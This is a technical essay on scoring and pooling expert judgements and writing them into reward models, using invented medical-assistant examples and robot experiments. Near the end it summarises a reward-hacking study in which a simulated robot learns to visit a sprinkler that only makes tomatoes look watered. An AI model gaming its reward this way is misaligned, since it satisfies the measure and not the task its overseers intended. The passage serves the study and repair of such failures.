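An expert can pass the calibration test without knowing anything useful. Suppose someone answers 1, 50 and 99 to every question about a percentage, and the true values lie evenly on either side of 50. The bin counts for 20 questions would be 0, 10, 10 and 0, which give a calibration score of about 0.24. The Classical Model therefore also measures informativeness, or how concentrated an expert's distribution is. For each question,

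information = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

where rₖ is the fraction of all possible values that lies in bin k. The analyst averages the result over the questions. For a percentage, the possible values run from 0 to 100. For other quantities, the analyst usually takes the span from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, stretches it if necessary to include the true answer, and adds 10% at each end.

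The expert who always answers 1, 50 and 99 gets an information score of only 0.08. On the question about brevity, the patient's reply of 60, 73 and 83 scores 1.05 and the physicians' reply of 46, 50 and 54 scores 1.96. The formula doesn't use the true answer, so the physicians score higher even though the true answer is far outside their range.

The score also depends on more than the width of the 90% range. Hanea and Nane calculate that replies of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, almost the same as the 1.14 for replies of 40, 50 and 60. The first range is three times as wide, but 45% of its probability lies between 15 and 17.

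The Classical Model weights each expert's contribution to the panel's combined answer by multiplying their calibration and information scores. Colson and Cooke report that information scores within a study typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. An expert therefore can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

### When seed questions share a cause

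The calibration score treats the seed questions as independent evidence, but often they aren't independent. Suppose the developers took their 20 pairs from five clinics, four from each, and the patients at one clinic were unusually rushed that month. All four results from that clinic would favour short answers more than anyone expected, so every expert might miss four times in the same direction because of a single surprise.

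*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) corrects for this by replacing the number of seeds, N, with an effective number. This is N divided by a "design effect", which grows with the correlation between the surprises. If surprises within each clinic have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is about 1.63, so the 20 seeds carry as much information as 12 independent ones. The physician's T falls from 12.4 to 24 × 0.311 = 7.5, and the calibration score rises from 0.006 to about 0.06, so answers that looked like a clear failure now narrowly pass.

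Calleo tested the effect of dependence between seeds on simulated experts who were perfectly calibrated by design, so about 5% of them should have scored below 0.05. With independent seeds, between 3% and 6% did. With 20 dependent seeds and a design effect of 1.75, 17.8% did. Adding more dependent seeds raised the rate further. In the most extreme case, 68.4% of the experts scored below 0.05 on 100 seeds, which carried only as much information as about 13 independent ones. When Calleo estimated the dependence from the experts' answers and corrected for it, the 17.8% fell to 7.1% and the 68.4% to 8.9%.

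Three real panels had answered seed questions about similar quantities in several regions and periods. Calleo estimates that each panel's 18 to 21 seeds gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. On a panel about oil and economic growth, correcting for this raised one expert's score from 0.011 to 0.107, and the expert still passed under every alternative assumption Calleo tried. On a panel about terrorism, one expert's score rose from 0.015 to 0.079, but only to 0.017 under a different assumption about which questions were related. On a panel about political violence, all 15 experts had scored below 0.001, and only one came close to passing after the correction.

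Shared causes can explain only part of the overconfidence that other researchers have found. In 45 older studies that Calleo reanalysed, 75.1% of the 453 experts scored below 0.05. Even if the seeds in every study counted as only half as many, 52.5% would still score below 0.05.

If every physician underestimates how many patients will choose the shorter answer, the patients may have been unusual or the physicians may share a false belief about patients. Calleo points out that one set of outcomes isn't enough to fully separate these explanations. Developers of a reward model need to find shared false beliefs, but they could easily dismiss one as the result of an odd sample. They can reduce this risk by drawing seeds from different clinics, years and medical conditions. Calleo also recommends recording these details for each seed, which takes almost no effort and lets an analyst estimate the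 dependence between seeds later.

### Whether a few seeds can separate experts

Even if the seed questions are independent, there may be too few of them. Williams and colleagues report that Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that ten questions cannot show whether an expert is calibrated. Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In the study by Williams and colleagues, which used ten seed questions, the Classical Model gave one of the three specialists no weight. Without the four questions that asked for a number out of 100,000, the same specialist would have received the largest weight.

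A short test detects large calibration errors more reliably than small ones. Colson and Cooke calculate that a calibrated expert's 90% ranges would miss the truth on four or more of ten questions only 1% of the time. An analyst who flags anyone with four or more misses would catch 83% of experts whose ranges contain the truth half the time, but only 35% of those whose ranges contain it 70% of the time. With 20 questions and a threshold of five misses, the analyst would catch 76% of the latter group.

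Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts reflect chance rather than lasting skill. For each of their 49 studies, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's experts 1,000 times, so that nobody in a shuffled panel was consistently better than anyone else. If luck explained the differences between real experts, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. The gap between real and shuffled panels also tended to be larger in studies with more seed questions.

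This is strong evidence that some experts are better calibrated than others, but it doesn't show that ten questions can identify them on a particular panel. Cooke and colleagues estimate that chance alone might explain the results in about a fifth of the studies. An expert who was tired for a whole session would also look consistently worse in their test. For the medical panel, it seems reasonable to use the scores to find experts whose ranges are badly wrong, but unwise to use them to rank everyone else.

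### Proper scoring rules

Critics have also complained, as Calleo notes, that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Under a strictly proper rule, experts get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. The calibration score can reward them for doing otherwise. The expert whose very wide ranges produced counts of 0, 10, 10 and 0 scored 0.24, but could have changed the counts to 1, 9, 9 and 1 and got a perfect score of 1 by deliberately giving one absurdly high answer and one absurdly low one. Colson and Cooke describe the model's full weighting rule, which combines both scores with a cut-off, as "asymptotic strictly proper". That guarantee holds as the number of seeds becomes very large, so it offers limited reassurance with 20.

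Williams and colleagues compared panels using the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. It equals −ln f(x), where f(x) is the probability density the expert gave to the true value, and lower is better. If the analyst fitted normal distributions to the replies about brevity, the patient would score about 2.9 and the physicians about 47. Under the calibration score, the physicians' reply would count as one miss, the same as any other.

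The logarithmic score is therefore better than the calibration score at exposing confident answers that are far from the truth, which do the most damage to a prior. But a single terrible answer can outweigh 19 good ones, even if the expert only misread the question. Both scores use the same replies, so an analyst can calculate both. The calibration score helps to show whether an expert's ranges are generally too narrow, and a very high logarithmic score on one question is a good reason to ask the expert about it.

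### What the scores leave out of a reward

Seed questions can test only claims of fact, which is their most important limit for a reward model. An analyst can score physicians on their forecasts of side effects or of patients' choices, but not on their view that safety matters more than brevity. Colson and Cooke, who deal only with quantities, note that experts can also provide preferences. If the developers used one score to weight each panel member's answers to every question, a good forecaster of side effects would also gain influence over value judgements.

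The developers also shouldn't assume that anyone on the panel can forecast patients' choices, since predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. If everyone does badly on the relevant seeds, or does well only by giving very wide ranges, the panel can offer little information about brevity, so the prior for the brevity weight should be wide.

Well-calibrated experts can also overlook something that matters. Suppose a physician who has never considered length sees 20 pairs that differ only in length, with the shorter answer labelled B in half of them. The physician sees no important difference and replies 25, 50 and 75 every time, but 73% of patients choose B when it is shorter and 27% when it is longer. All 20 true values fall between 25 and 75, ten on each side of 50, so the calibration score is again 0.24. The physician passes, even though a median of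 50 converts to a brevity weight of zero.

The analyst in that example knew to vary length. But an analyst who writes seed questions from the panel's own list of features will leave out whatever the panel left out, and the experts may score well on everything that remains. An omitted feature can affect the results if the analyst instead takes pairs at random from real conversations. A poor score would still show only that something was wrong with the forecasts. To find the cause, the analyst would have to compare the experts' errors with properties of the answers that the panel had not mentioned, starting with simple ones such as word count.

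## Combining experts who disagree

Scoring shows how far to trust each expert's ranges, but the developers still need one prior for each weight, and even well-calibrated experts can disagree. Suppose a nurse on the medical panel puts the brevity weight at 0.2, expecting about 55 of every 100 patients to choose an answer that is one unit shorter. A carer, who looks after a sick parent, puts it at 1.0, or about 73 patients in every 100. Both state a standard deviation of 0.1, so each considers the other's figure practically impossible. (These figures are invented too.)

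### Linear and logarithmic pools

The simplest way to combine the two is a linear pool, which averages the experts' distributions:

f(w) = Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ(w).

A logarithmic pool multiplies them instead:

f(w) = c × ∏ᵢ fᵢ(w)^aᵢ.

In both formulas, fᵢ is expert i's distribution and aᵢ is that expert's weight. The weights add up to one, and the constant c makes the combined probabilities add up to one too.

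With equal shares, both pools have a mean of 0.6, but the linear pool is wider. Its variance is the experts' own variance plus the variance between their best guesses, or 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17, so its standard deviation is 0.41. For normal distributions, the precision of the logarithmic pool is the average of the experts' precisions. Both experts have a precision of 100, so the pool has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as each expert's.

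The logarithmic pool therefore puts a 68% probability on a weight between 0.5 and 0.7. The nurse and the carer would each give that range a probability of about 0.1%, so the developers would be confident of something that neither expert believes. Williams and colleagues warn about this problem. They also warn that an expert who gives a value zero probability vetoes it for the whole group. For example, a physician who ruled out any brevity weight above 0.1 would overrule everyone else on the panel.

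Analysts can also make this mistake by averaging the experts' percentiles. The nurse's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 0.04, 0.20 and 0.36, and the carer's are 0.84, 1.00 and 1.16. The averages are 0.44, 0.60 and 0.76, which describe the same narrow distribution around 0.6 as the logarithmic pool. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaged percentiles failed the calibration test in 18 of 33 expert panels. When Hemming and colleagues compared methods on eight groups forecasting events on the Great Barrier Reef, averaged percentiles had a median score (calibration times information) of 0.14, compared with 0.41 for an equally weighted linear pool.

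The choice of pool also affects how much the developers can learn later. Suppose they collect 100 pairs of answers that differ by one unit of brevity, and patients choose the shorter answer in 73 of them.

| Prior for the brevity weight | Mean | Standard deviation | Estimate after 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Carer alone | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Equal linear pool | 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
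| Equal logarithmic pool | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| One wide normal distribution | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

The linear pool has two peaks, one for each expert. The patients' choices are about 270 times more probable under the carer's distribution than under the nurse's, so nearly all the probability moves to the carer's peak. The logarithmic pool has a single narrow peak in the wrong place, and its estimate would still be only 0.86 after 1,000 pairs.

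The linear pool does badly if both experts are wrong and the truth lies between their estimates. If 65 of the 100 patients had chosen the shorter answer, which implies a weight of about 0.6, the pool would put less than 1% of its probability between 0.5 and 0.7. A practical remedy is to replace the two peaks with one wide normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation as the pool. The model then learns a little more slowly when one expert is right, but the distribution leaves no gap between the two estimates.

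*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites evidence that logarithmic pooling typically beats linear pooling on real forecasts, and illustrates why with a monster that may be under one of three beds. If two people each look under a different bed and see nothing, the monster is probably under the third. A linear pool gives that bed a probability of only 49.98%, because it averages each person's near-certainty about one bed with the other person's ignorance about it. A logarithmic pool keeps both observations. It works well when experts have different evidence, but the nurse and the carer have conflicting beliefs about the same quantity.

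Logarithmic pooling also gives the same posterior whether the team pools before or after the experts see the data, and *LLM-Prior* (2025) cites a proof that no other pooling formula does. With a linear pool, the order matters. If the nurse and the carer had each updated on the 100 pairs and the developers had then averaged the results with equal weights, the mean would have been 0.67 instead of 1.00. Pooling before looking at the data lets the patients' choices shift influence from one expert to the other, which is an advantage for developers who want to find out which expert is right.

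Either formula needs someone to set the shares. In *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions*, de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2015) give a small example with four experts. One method gave all the weight to a single expert, and another gave each expert about a quarter. The pooled distributions were still similar because the experts roughly agreed. The shares would matter far more with the nurse and the carer. Giving the carer 80% would move the logarithmic pool's mean from 0.6 to 0.84 without widening the distribution.

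### Agreeing on a distribution instead

SHELF doesn't need to assign weights to the experts, because they agree on one distribution themselves. Their distribution can differ from anything a formula would produce. In the trial that Williams and colleagues studied, equal linear pooling produced two-peaked distributions for several quantities. One of these distributions made a detection rate of 80% or 100% likely but 90% unlikely, which the researchers considered implausible. For two other quantities, the group's conclusion differed somewhat from every member's first answer.

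A discussion can also uncover why the numbers differ. The nurse may have been picturing patients on a ward with plenty of time to read, and the carer someone checking a phone between appointments. If so, both could be right, and the reward needs a different brevity weight for each setting. Averaging the two figures with a formula would have hidden this. But Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) note in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* that agreement in a group can also come from social pressure. If the nurse simply gave way, the group would report a narrow distribution around the carer's figure, with no record of the dispute. The analyst should therefore keep the private estimates as well.

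### Cooke's performance weights

The Classical Model uses a linear pool and sets the shares from the seed questions. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the rule as

aₑ ∝ Cₑ × Kₑ if Cₑ ≥ α, and aₑ = 0 otherwise,

where Cₑ is expert e's calibration score, Kₑ is the information score and α is a cut-off. To choose α, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the one with the highest product of calibration and information. This often leaves out experts with good scores of their own. Cooke's explanation is that a smaller group already captures what they had to contribute.

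In the earlier example, the patient's calibration score was 0.62 and the physician's was 0.006. If their average information scores were 1.05 and 1.96, multiplying each person's two scores would give 0.65 for the patient and 0.012 for the physician. The patient would then have 98% of the influence and the physician 2%. Any calibration cut-off between 0.006 and 0.62 would remove the physician.

Giving an expert a 2% weight instead of none can matter for a reward model. Suppose the seed questions favoured the nurse, who received 98% of the weight, although the carer was right about brevity. After the same 100 pairs, the carer's share of the probability would rise from 2% to about 85%. If the cut-off had removed the carer, the estimate would be the nurse's 0.34, and no amount of data could bring the carer's view back. Developers who use performance weights should probably leave every expert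 a small share, even though this gives up the cut-off's theoretical guarantee.

### Do performance weights work?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professionally commissioned studies from 2006 to early 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weights had the higher combined score in all but one study. However, the comparison was in-sample, so it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the results. The ideal test would use the questions the clients wanted answered, but the true answers rarely become known.

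Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether performance weights kept their advantage on questions not used to set them. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, used the same approach on 40 studies and found no significant difference, although their earlier analysis of 28 had favoured performance weights.

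Cooke (2013) replied in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and a coin has landed heads and tails equally often. If the experts are weighted by how well they predicted the tosses, they get equal weights and the pool correctly predicts 50%. If one tail is removed, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the pool's probability of tails drops to 32%. The pool is then tested on the tail that was removed. Removing a head has the reverse effect. Over ten tosses, the pool's likelihood score falls to about a hundredth of what it should be.

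The objection to the test is convincing, but it also reveals a weakness in the method. In one study with 23 seed questions, removing a single question could change an expert's weight from 0.77 to as little as 0.41 or as much as 1. Developers might reasonably hesitate to use weights that depend so heavily on one question.

Colson and Cooke tried to avoid the bias by dividing the seed questions into training and test sets in every possible way. When 80% of the questions went into training, performance weights had a higher average score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur about once in a thousand times. The combined score for performance weights was typically 1.44 times that for equal weights, compared with 3.36 times in-sample. In one study on surgery, performance weights did worse at every training size.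 Neither the number of experts nor the number of seed questions predicted where performance weights would succeed, but they did better on panels whose best expert was well calibrated.

On the test questions, the performance-weighted pools were less well calibrated than the equal-weighted pools, scoring about 75% as high, but were about twice as informative. Their combined score was higher because it rewards narrower distributions. A narrower, less reliable prior makes an expert's error hard to correct, so the higher combined score doesn't show that performance weights would produce a better reward model.

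Results on other scores are mixed. When Williams and colleagues left out one question at a time, performance weights did slightly better than equal weights on the logarithmic score (36.3 against 37.3), but their panel was tiny. Hemming and colleagues concluded that performance weights can improve a panel's judgements, but that nobody can guarantee this in advance. For the medical panel, equal weights are a sensible default. The developers could use unequal weights if an expert's ranges were clearly far too narrow, or if performance weights also did better on seed questions held back for testing.

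### Experts who share a source

Equal weights can still give one source of information too much influence. By the same reasoning as the formula for a panel's error, k experts whose errors all have correlation ρ count as about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent experts, or 1.4 for ten experts with a correlation of 0.67.

Ignoring the correlation is most dangerous when an analyst multiplies the distributions as if each expert had separate evidence. Ten physicians who each gave a brevity weight of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would then produce a prior with a standard deviation of 0.03. If patients chose the shorter answer in 73 of 100 pairs, the weight would reach only 0.02, compared with 0.18 with a single physician. Linear and logarithmic pools avoid this because their shares add up to one, so ten identical opinions leave the distribution unchanged.

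Equal shares don't prevent a large group from outvoting a small one. On a panel of nine physicians and one patient, they give the patient 10%. If the physicians' errors have a correlation of 0.67, the nine provide about as much independent information as 1.4 people, and weighting by that information would give the patient roughly 41%. An analyst will rarely know the correlation that precisely. The three specialists whom Williams and colleagues consulted had pairwise correlations of 0.68, −0.02 and −0.63 across ten questions, but ten questions are too few to estimate any of these correlations well. It may be simpler to ask the experts where their beliefs come from, group those who rely on the same guidelines or training, and give each group one share.

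Changing how much each expert counts cannot restore a feature that the whole panel missed. If every expert gives brevity a weight of zero, its combined weight is still zero when the experts are weighted by performance.

### When the disagreement is about values

More choices would show whether the nurse's or the carer's estimate was closer, but they can't settle a disagreement about what the assistant should value. An analyst who receives only two numbers can't tell which kind of disagreement they reflect, and a pooling formula treats both kinds the same way.

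Preference data can hide a split in the same way. Suppose half the patients have a brevity weight of 1 and the other half have a weight of −1, because they find short answers dismissive. In the first half, 73% choose the shorter answer, and in the second half 27% do, so the choices divide evenly overall and a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to them gives brevity a weight of zero. This appears to confirm the physicians' claim that nobody cares about length, even though every patient does. Collecting more pairs will only make the developers more certain of this estimate.

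*PEBS* (2026) describes a similar problem with annotators who use a 0–100 rating scale in different ways. A model that pools their ratings fits an average rater who matches none of the real ones. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that people's ratings of AI answers often fall into separate clusters or at opposite extremes, instead of varying slightly around a shared average.

Not every disagreement reflects different values, though. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Consistent differences between lenient and strict physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Weighting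 physicians by past performance would therefore probably have achieved little.

Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. An analyst should therefore check that two physicians were judging the same situation before concluding that they want different things. This won't resolve most disputes, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the particular case in ways the study couldn't identify, and could include differences in values as well as inconsistency.

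### Keeping the disagreement

One alternative to averaging is to learn several rewards. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used people's choices between simulated robot movements to train four reward models that shared some parts. Another network set how much each model counted for a given movement. With choices from 100 people, robots trained on this combined reward averaged 84.3 on a set of locomotion tasks, compared with 77.4 for a single reward model. When the choices came from only ten people, whose preferences were more alike, the difference was negligible. On a door-opening task where people mostly agreed about what mattered, the single model did better.

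This method still gives each movement one score, and the network that mixes the models takes the movement as input but not the identity of the person judging it. It can learn that people care about balance in one situation and speed in another, but not that two people want opposite things in the same situation. A reward model needs information about whose preference it is predicting to capture that disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of models that learn from disagreement, describes ways to keep a separate component for each annotator. One is partial pooling, which estimates each person's preferences separately but pulls the estimates towards the group average when that person has supplied little data. A patient who had made only five choices would get nearly the average brevity weight, while one who had made 500 would get a weight based almost entirely on their own choices.

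Developers can also keep one reward model but have it predict how experts' judgements vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies models that predict a spread as well as an average score, and compares them with a model trained on majority votes, which give a narrow win and a unanimous one the same label. A spread can't distinguish two opposing camps from a group that is generally unsure. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* instead predicts a whole distribution of scores, which had several peaks more often where people disagreed more. Developers could use predicted disagreement to decide when to send an answer to a human or have the assistant ask the patient what they want.

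At some point the assistant still has to give an answer, and somebody has to decide whose preference prevails. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) asks whether the goal should be average satisfaction, a particular group's preferences, each person's own preferences or a compromise that is robust to disagreement. The choice can reverse the result. Suppose 60% of patients have a brevity weight of 1 and 40% have a weight of −2:

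| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Shorter answers, by 60% to 40% |
| Average of the patients' weights | Longer answers, with a weight of −0.2 |
| One Bradley-Terry model for all choices | Almost indifferent, with a weight of −0.05 |
| Least harm to the worse-off group | Longer answers |

A team that fits one reward model to everyone's choices has adopted the third rule, perhaps without noticing. Using the rules that compare weights also means assuming that a patient with a weight of −2 cares twice as much as one with a weight of 1, when the first patient may only choose more consistently. Majority voting avoids that assumption but doesn't account for how strongly anyone feels.

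The developers should choose the rule for combining the experts' judgements before they see which result it gives, and record who chose it. They may not need a vote on how long answers should be, since each patient could set that for themselves. But they can't leave the choice to each patient when one policy must cover everyone, such as whether the assistant should ever recommend a dose without a physician's approval.

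## Writing expert judgement into the reward model

However the developers combine their experts' views, those views affect the assistant only once they are part of the reward model. The developers can write them in as a probability distribution over the weights, as a fixed reward to which training adds a correction, as the list of features the reward may use, or as a batch of expert-labelled pairs. The physicians' belief that patients don't care about length would be easy to overturn in some of these forms and impossible in others.

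### A distribution over the weights

When the reward is linear, the pooled distribution can serve directly as the prior. For several weights at once, a normal prior is

p(w) ∝ exp(−½ (w − μ)ᵀ Λ (w − μ)).

Here μ lists the best guess for each weight, and Λ is the precision matrix, which sets how strongly the prior pulls each weight towards that guess. To find the most probable weights after seeing the choices, the developers minimise the total Bradley-Terry loss plus ½ (w − μ)ᵀ Λ (w − μ). If a feature's entries in Λ are all zero, the data alone determine its weight.

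A prior can pull the weights of some features more strongly than others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) used such a prior to teach a robot arm from demonstrations followed by choices between movements. People who demonstrate a task attend to some features and neglect others. The prior kept the demonstrations' estimates for well-taught features, had zero precision for neglected ones so that it didn't pull their weights, and pulled the weight towards zero for any feature that a language model judged irrelevant. In simulation, the learned rewards did 13.0% better than the standard method's after five choices and 11.3% better after ten. A study with 12 participants also found a clear improvement, but it gave the robot the correct sorting of features, so it didn't test what happens when the sorting is wrong.

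In the simulations, the robot sometimes classed a well-taught feature as neglected. It then lost a good estimate and did worse until it had enough choices to replace it. Classing an important feature as irrelevant is a harder mistake to undo because the prior then holds the feature's weight near zero. The physicians made this mistake with brevity. The developers of the medical assistant could keep the physicians' estimate for correctness and set the prior's precision for brevity close to zero.

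The prior can also affect which data the developers collect. Merker and colleagues' robot picks the pair of movements whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most, so most of its comparisons test features with wide priors. If the medical assistant's developers chose pairs this way, the physicians' narrow range around zero would lead to fewer comparisons that test brevity, and the error would take even longer to correct.

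Preference data can change the weight on any feature in the formula, as long as the prior gives other values some probability and the collected pairs compare options that differ on that feature. The data can't add a feature that the formula leaves out. The approach also needs weights that people can interpret, which large neural networks lack.

### A fixed expert reward plus a learned correction

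Experts can instead supply a complete reward function, even a rough one, and leave a neural network to learn what is wrong with it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write the reward as

r(x) = r⁰(x) + r′(x, r⁰(x)).

The input x is an answer for the assistant, and a situation and an action for a robot. The expert reward r⁰ stays fixed while the network learns the correction r′ from preference data. The network's inputs are x and the expert score r⁰(x).

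This structure follows from a normal prior centred on the expert reward. Suppose the developers' belief about the reward of each x has mean r⁰(x) and standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

log p(D | r) − Σ (r(x) − r⁰(x))² / 2s².

The first term is minus the total Bradley-Terry loss. In the second, r(x) − r⁰(x) is just the correction r′. The most probable reward is therefore the one that minimises

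Bradley-Terry loss + (1 / 2s²) Σ r′(x)².

Each correction adds a penalty to the total, so it must improve the fit to the choices enough to offset that penalty. A correction of 0.5 adds 12.5 when s is 0.1, but only 0.125 when s is 1. Enough consistent choices can outweigh the penalty for any correction.

For their robots, however, Cao and colleagues replaced this penalty with a tanh function at the end of the correction network, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. Corrections within that range are not penalised and larger ones can't occur, so the working version has a harder limit than the normal prior in the derivation.

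### Robot experiments

Cao and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks, running training ten times per task with different random seeds. In four tasks a robot arm handled objects, for example by pressing a button or opening a door, and in two a robot walked. The last two repeated arm tasks with camera images instead of exact positions. A script with access to the true reward labelled the pairs.

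The expert rewards came from three sources. The researchers wrote one themselves, and for most arm tasks it gave more points the closer the hand was to the object and the object was to its goal. GPT-5 wrote the second as code. The third was learned from demonstrations. Yu and colleagues explain that this method trains a classifier to tell expert behaviour from the policy's own, then extracts a reward from the classifier.

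All three kinds of prior clearly outperformed PEBBLE, the same learning method without a prior, and the advantage was large when labels were scarce. On an arm task that normally used 5,000 labels, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% with about 500, while the hand-written and GPT-5 priors kept it at 85% or more. The priors also helped more on harder tasks. When the researchers moved the trained policies to a physical arm, both methods eventually learned to push a cube to a target, with success rates of 95% and 90%. When the task was to pick the cube up and carry it, the method with a prior succeeded 95% of the time and PEBBLE never did.

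The expert reward was not enough by itself. On two arm tasks, policies trained only on a prior succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 100%. A correction may have to fix errors like the one in GPT-5's reward for walking, which used the right three quantities (speed, upright posture and height) but added them together, whereas the true reward multiplied posture by speed. As a result, a robot could collect half the available points by standing still. The robot learned more slowly with this prior than with a hand-written one that only rewarded staying upright.

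A prior can also protect against bad labels. On the button task, Cao and colleagues flipped a share of the labels at random and measured how often the trained robot succeeded:

| Reward model | 10% wrong labels | 15% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written prior | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 prior | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Prior from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The baseline here was a different method, Meta-Reward-Net. The prior doesn't depend on the labels, so wrong labels can't corrupt it. But random flips affect obvious comparisons as often as close ones, while patients are more likely to make mistakes on close ones. When the errors followed that pattern, using the Bradley-Terry model, PEBBLE still succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 86.6% to 98.5% with a prior. If labels are only ordinarily inconsistent, the gain developers can expect from a prior is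 probably closer to this than to the difference between 16% and 98.8%.

These results come mostly from simulated labels, and the demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward. In the one test with human labels, five volunteers made 400 choices on a window-opening task. The prior helped again, but the screen showed each clip's total reward as a guide. The experiments give good evidence that a roughly correct reward saves labels, but they don't test rewards elicited from a panel of experts.

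### When the expert reward is backwards

A prior that helps a reward model withstand wrong labels might also slow its learning from correct labels that contradict the prior. Cao and colleagues tested an extreme case by multiplying the hand-written prior by −1, so that the robot earned more points the further it stayed from its goal. A policy trained on this reward alone failed, but one trained with the correction reached 100% success on the button task.

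The learned reward could recover from the reversed prior because the correction network takes the prior's value as an input. If the preferred behaviour keeps getting lower prior scores, the network can learn to reverse them. For example, if the prior gives −0.3 where it should give 0.3, a correction of 0.6 fixes it, and subtracting twice the prior works wherever the prior lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The learned reward agreed with nearly all the true preferences within 50,000 steps, or roughly 500 labels. On a door-unlocking task, however, the robot learned more slowly with the reversed prior than PEBBLE did with no prior.

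A reversed prior is unusually easy to correct, because it contains all the right information with the wrong sign. By contrast, the physicians' reward contains nothing about length, so no rule applied to their score alone could recover the patients' preference. The correction network could still learn it, because it also takes the answer as an input. This is an advantage over a distribution over weights, which can't correct for a feature nobody listed.

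### The limits of a bounded correction

The tanh function limits the correction to less than 1 point per step in either direction, so some errors in the prior are permanent. Suppose a person compares two clips of robot movement, and the prior favours the worse clip by more than 2 points at every step. The correction can add almost 1 point per step to the better clip and subtract almost 1 from the worse one, which closes the gap by less than 2. The reward model will then rank the pair wrongly however many labels it receives. This is an inference from the architecture, and Cao and colleagues report no such failure. They do note that the correction could not fix a prior with a far larger spread than its own, and they rescale large priors to prevent this.

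For the medical assistant, each answer counts as a single step. Suppose the physicians' reward gives a long answer 2.5 points more than a short one that 73% of patients prefer. The largest possible correction is 2 points, which leaves the long answer ahead by 0.5, so the model predicts that at most 38% of patients will choose the short one. If the lead were 1.5 points, the correction could reverse the ranking but could not raise the predicted share above 62%. Rescaling the physicians' scores helps only partly. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of randomly chosen pairs will differ by more than 2 points. Developers who want to be able to correct every such error can use the squared penalty from the derivation instead of tanh, or allow a wider range of corrections.

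Another option is to limit the expert reward as well as the correction. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) clips both parts to the range from −0.5 to 0.5, so the correction can always at least cancel the written reward. It also uses preference data to change the written part, by having a language model propose several versions and keeping the one that best predicts the labels. Across seven robot-arm tasks, the written reward alone gave an average success rate of 83% and the learned part alone 59%, while the two together reached 99% with about 500 labels per task. A vision-language model supplied the labels, so these results are also weak evidence about human preferences.

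A correction can also fail because nobody collects the comparisons it needs. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested Residual Reward Models with priors that led to seriously bad behaviour. In one test, a robot in a small grid world was supposed to water tomatoes, but the prior also gave points for visiting a sprinkler that only made the tomatoes look watered. The first policy headed straight for the sprinkler. Comparisons between its routes taught the reward model to value the few tomatoes along the way, so the next policy took the same path, and no policy explored the tomatoes elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the tanh limit but blame the failure on the narrow range of comparisons.

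Their own method compares the policy's behaviour with that of a separate reference policy, which can be poor. It also penalises corrections on pairs that the prior already ranks correctly, and the penalty weakens as evidence accumulates. The method matched or beat the alternatives in all four test environments, again with simulated labels.

The medical assistant could have the same problem. If the physicians' reward leads it to write only long answers, patients will only compare long answers with each other, and the developers will learn little about how patients judge short ones. The developers should therefore keep some short answers in the comparisons, even while the reward gives them low scores.

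### A chosen set of features

Experts who can say what matters but not how much can choose the features and leave the weights to the data. The reward is again a weighted sum,

r(x) = Σₖ wₖ φₖ(x),

where the experts choose the properties φₖ and the developers fit the weights wₖ to people's choices. Preference data can give any listed feature any weight, positive or negative, with no prior pulling it back.

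A short list of features saves preference data because there are fewer trade-offs to learn. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that learning a person's trade-offs between d features to within an error of ε takes at least on the order of d × log(1/ε) comparisons. Going from thirty features to three reduces this minimum about tenfold for the same accuracy.

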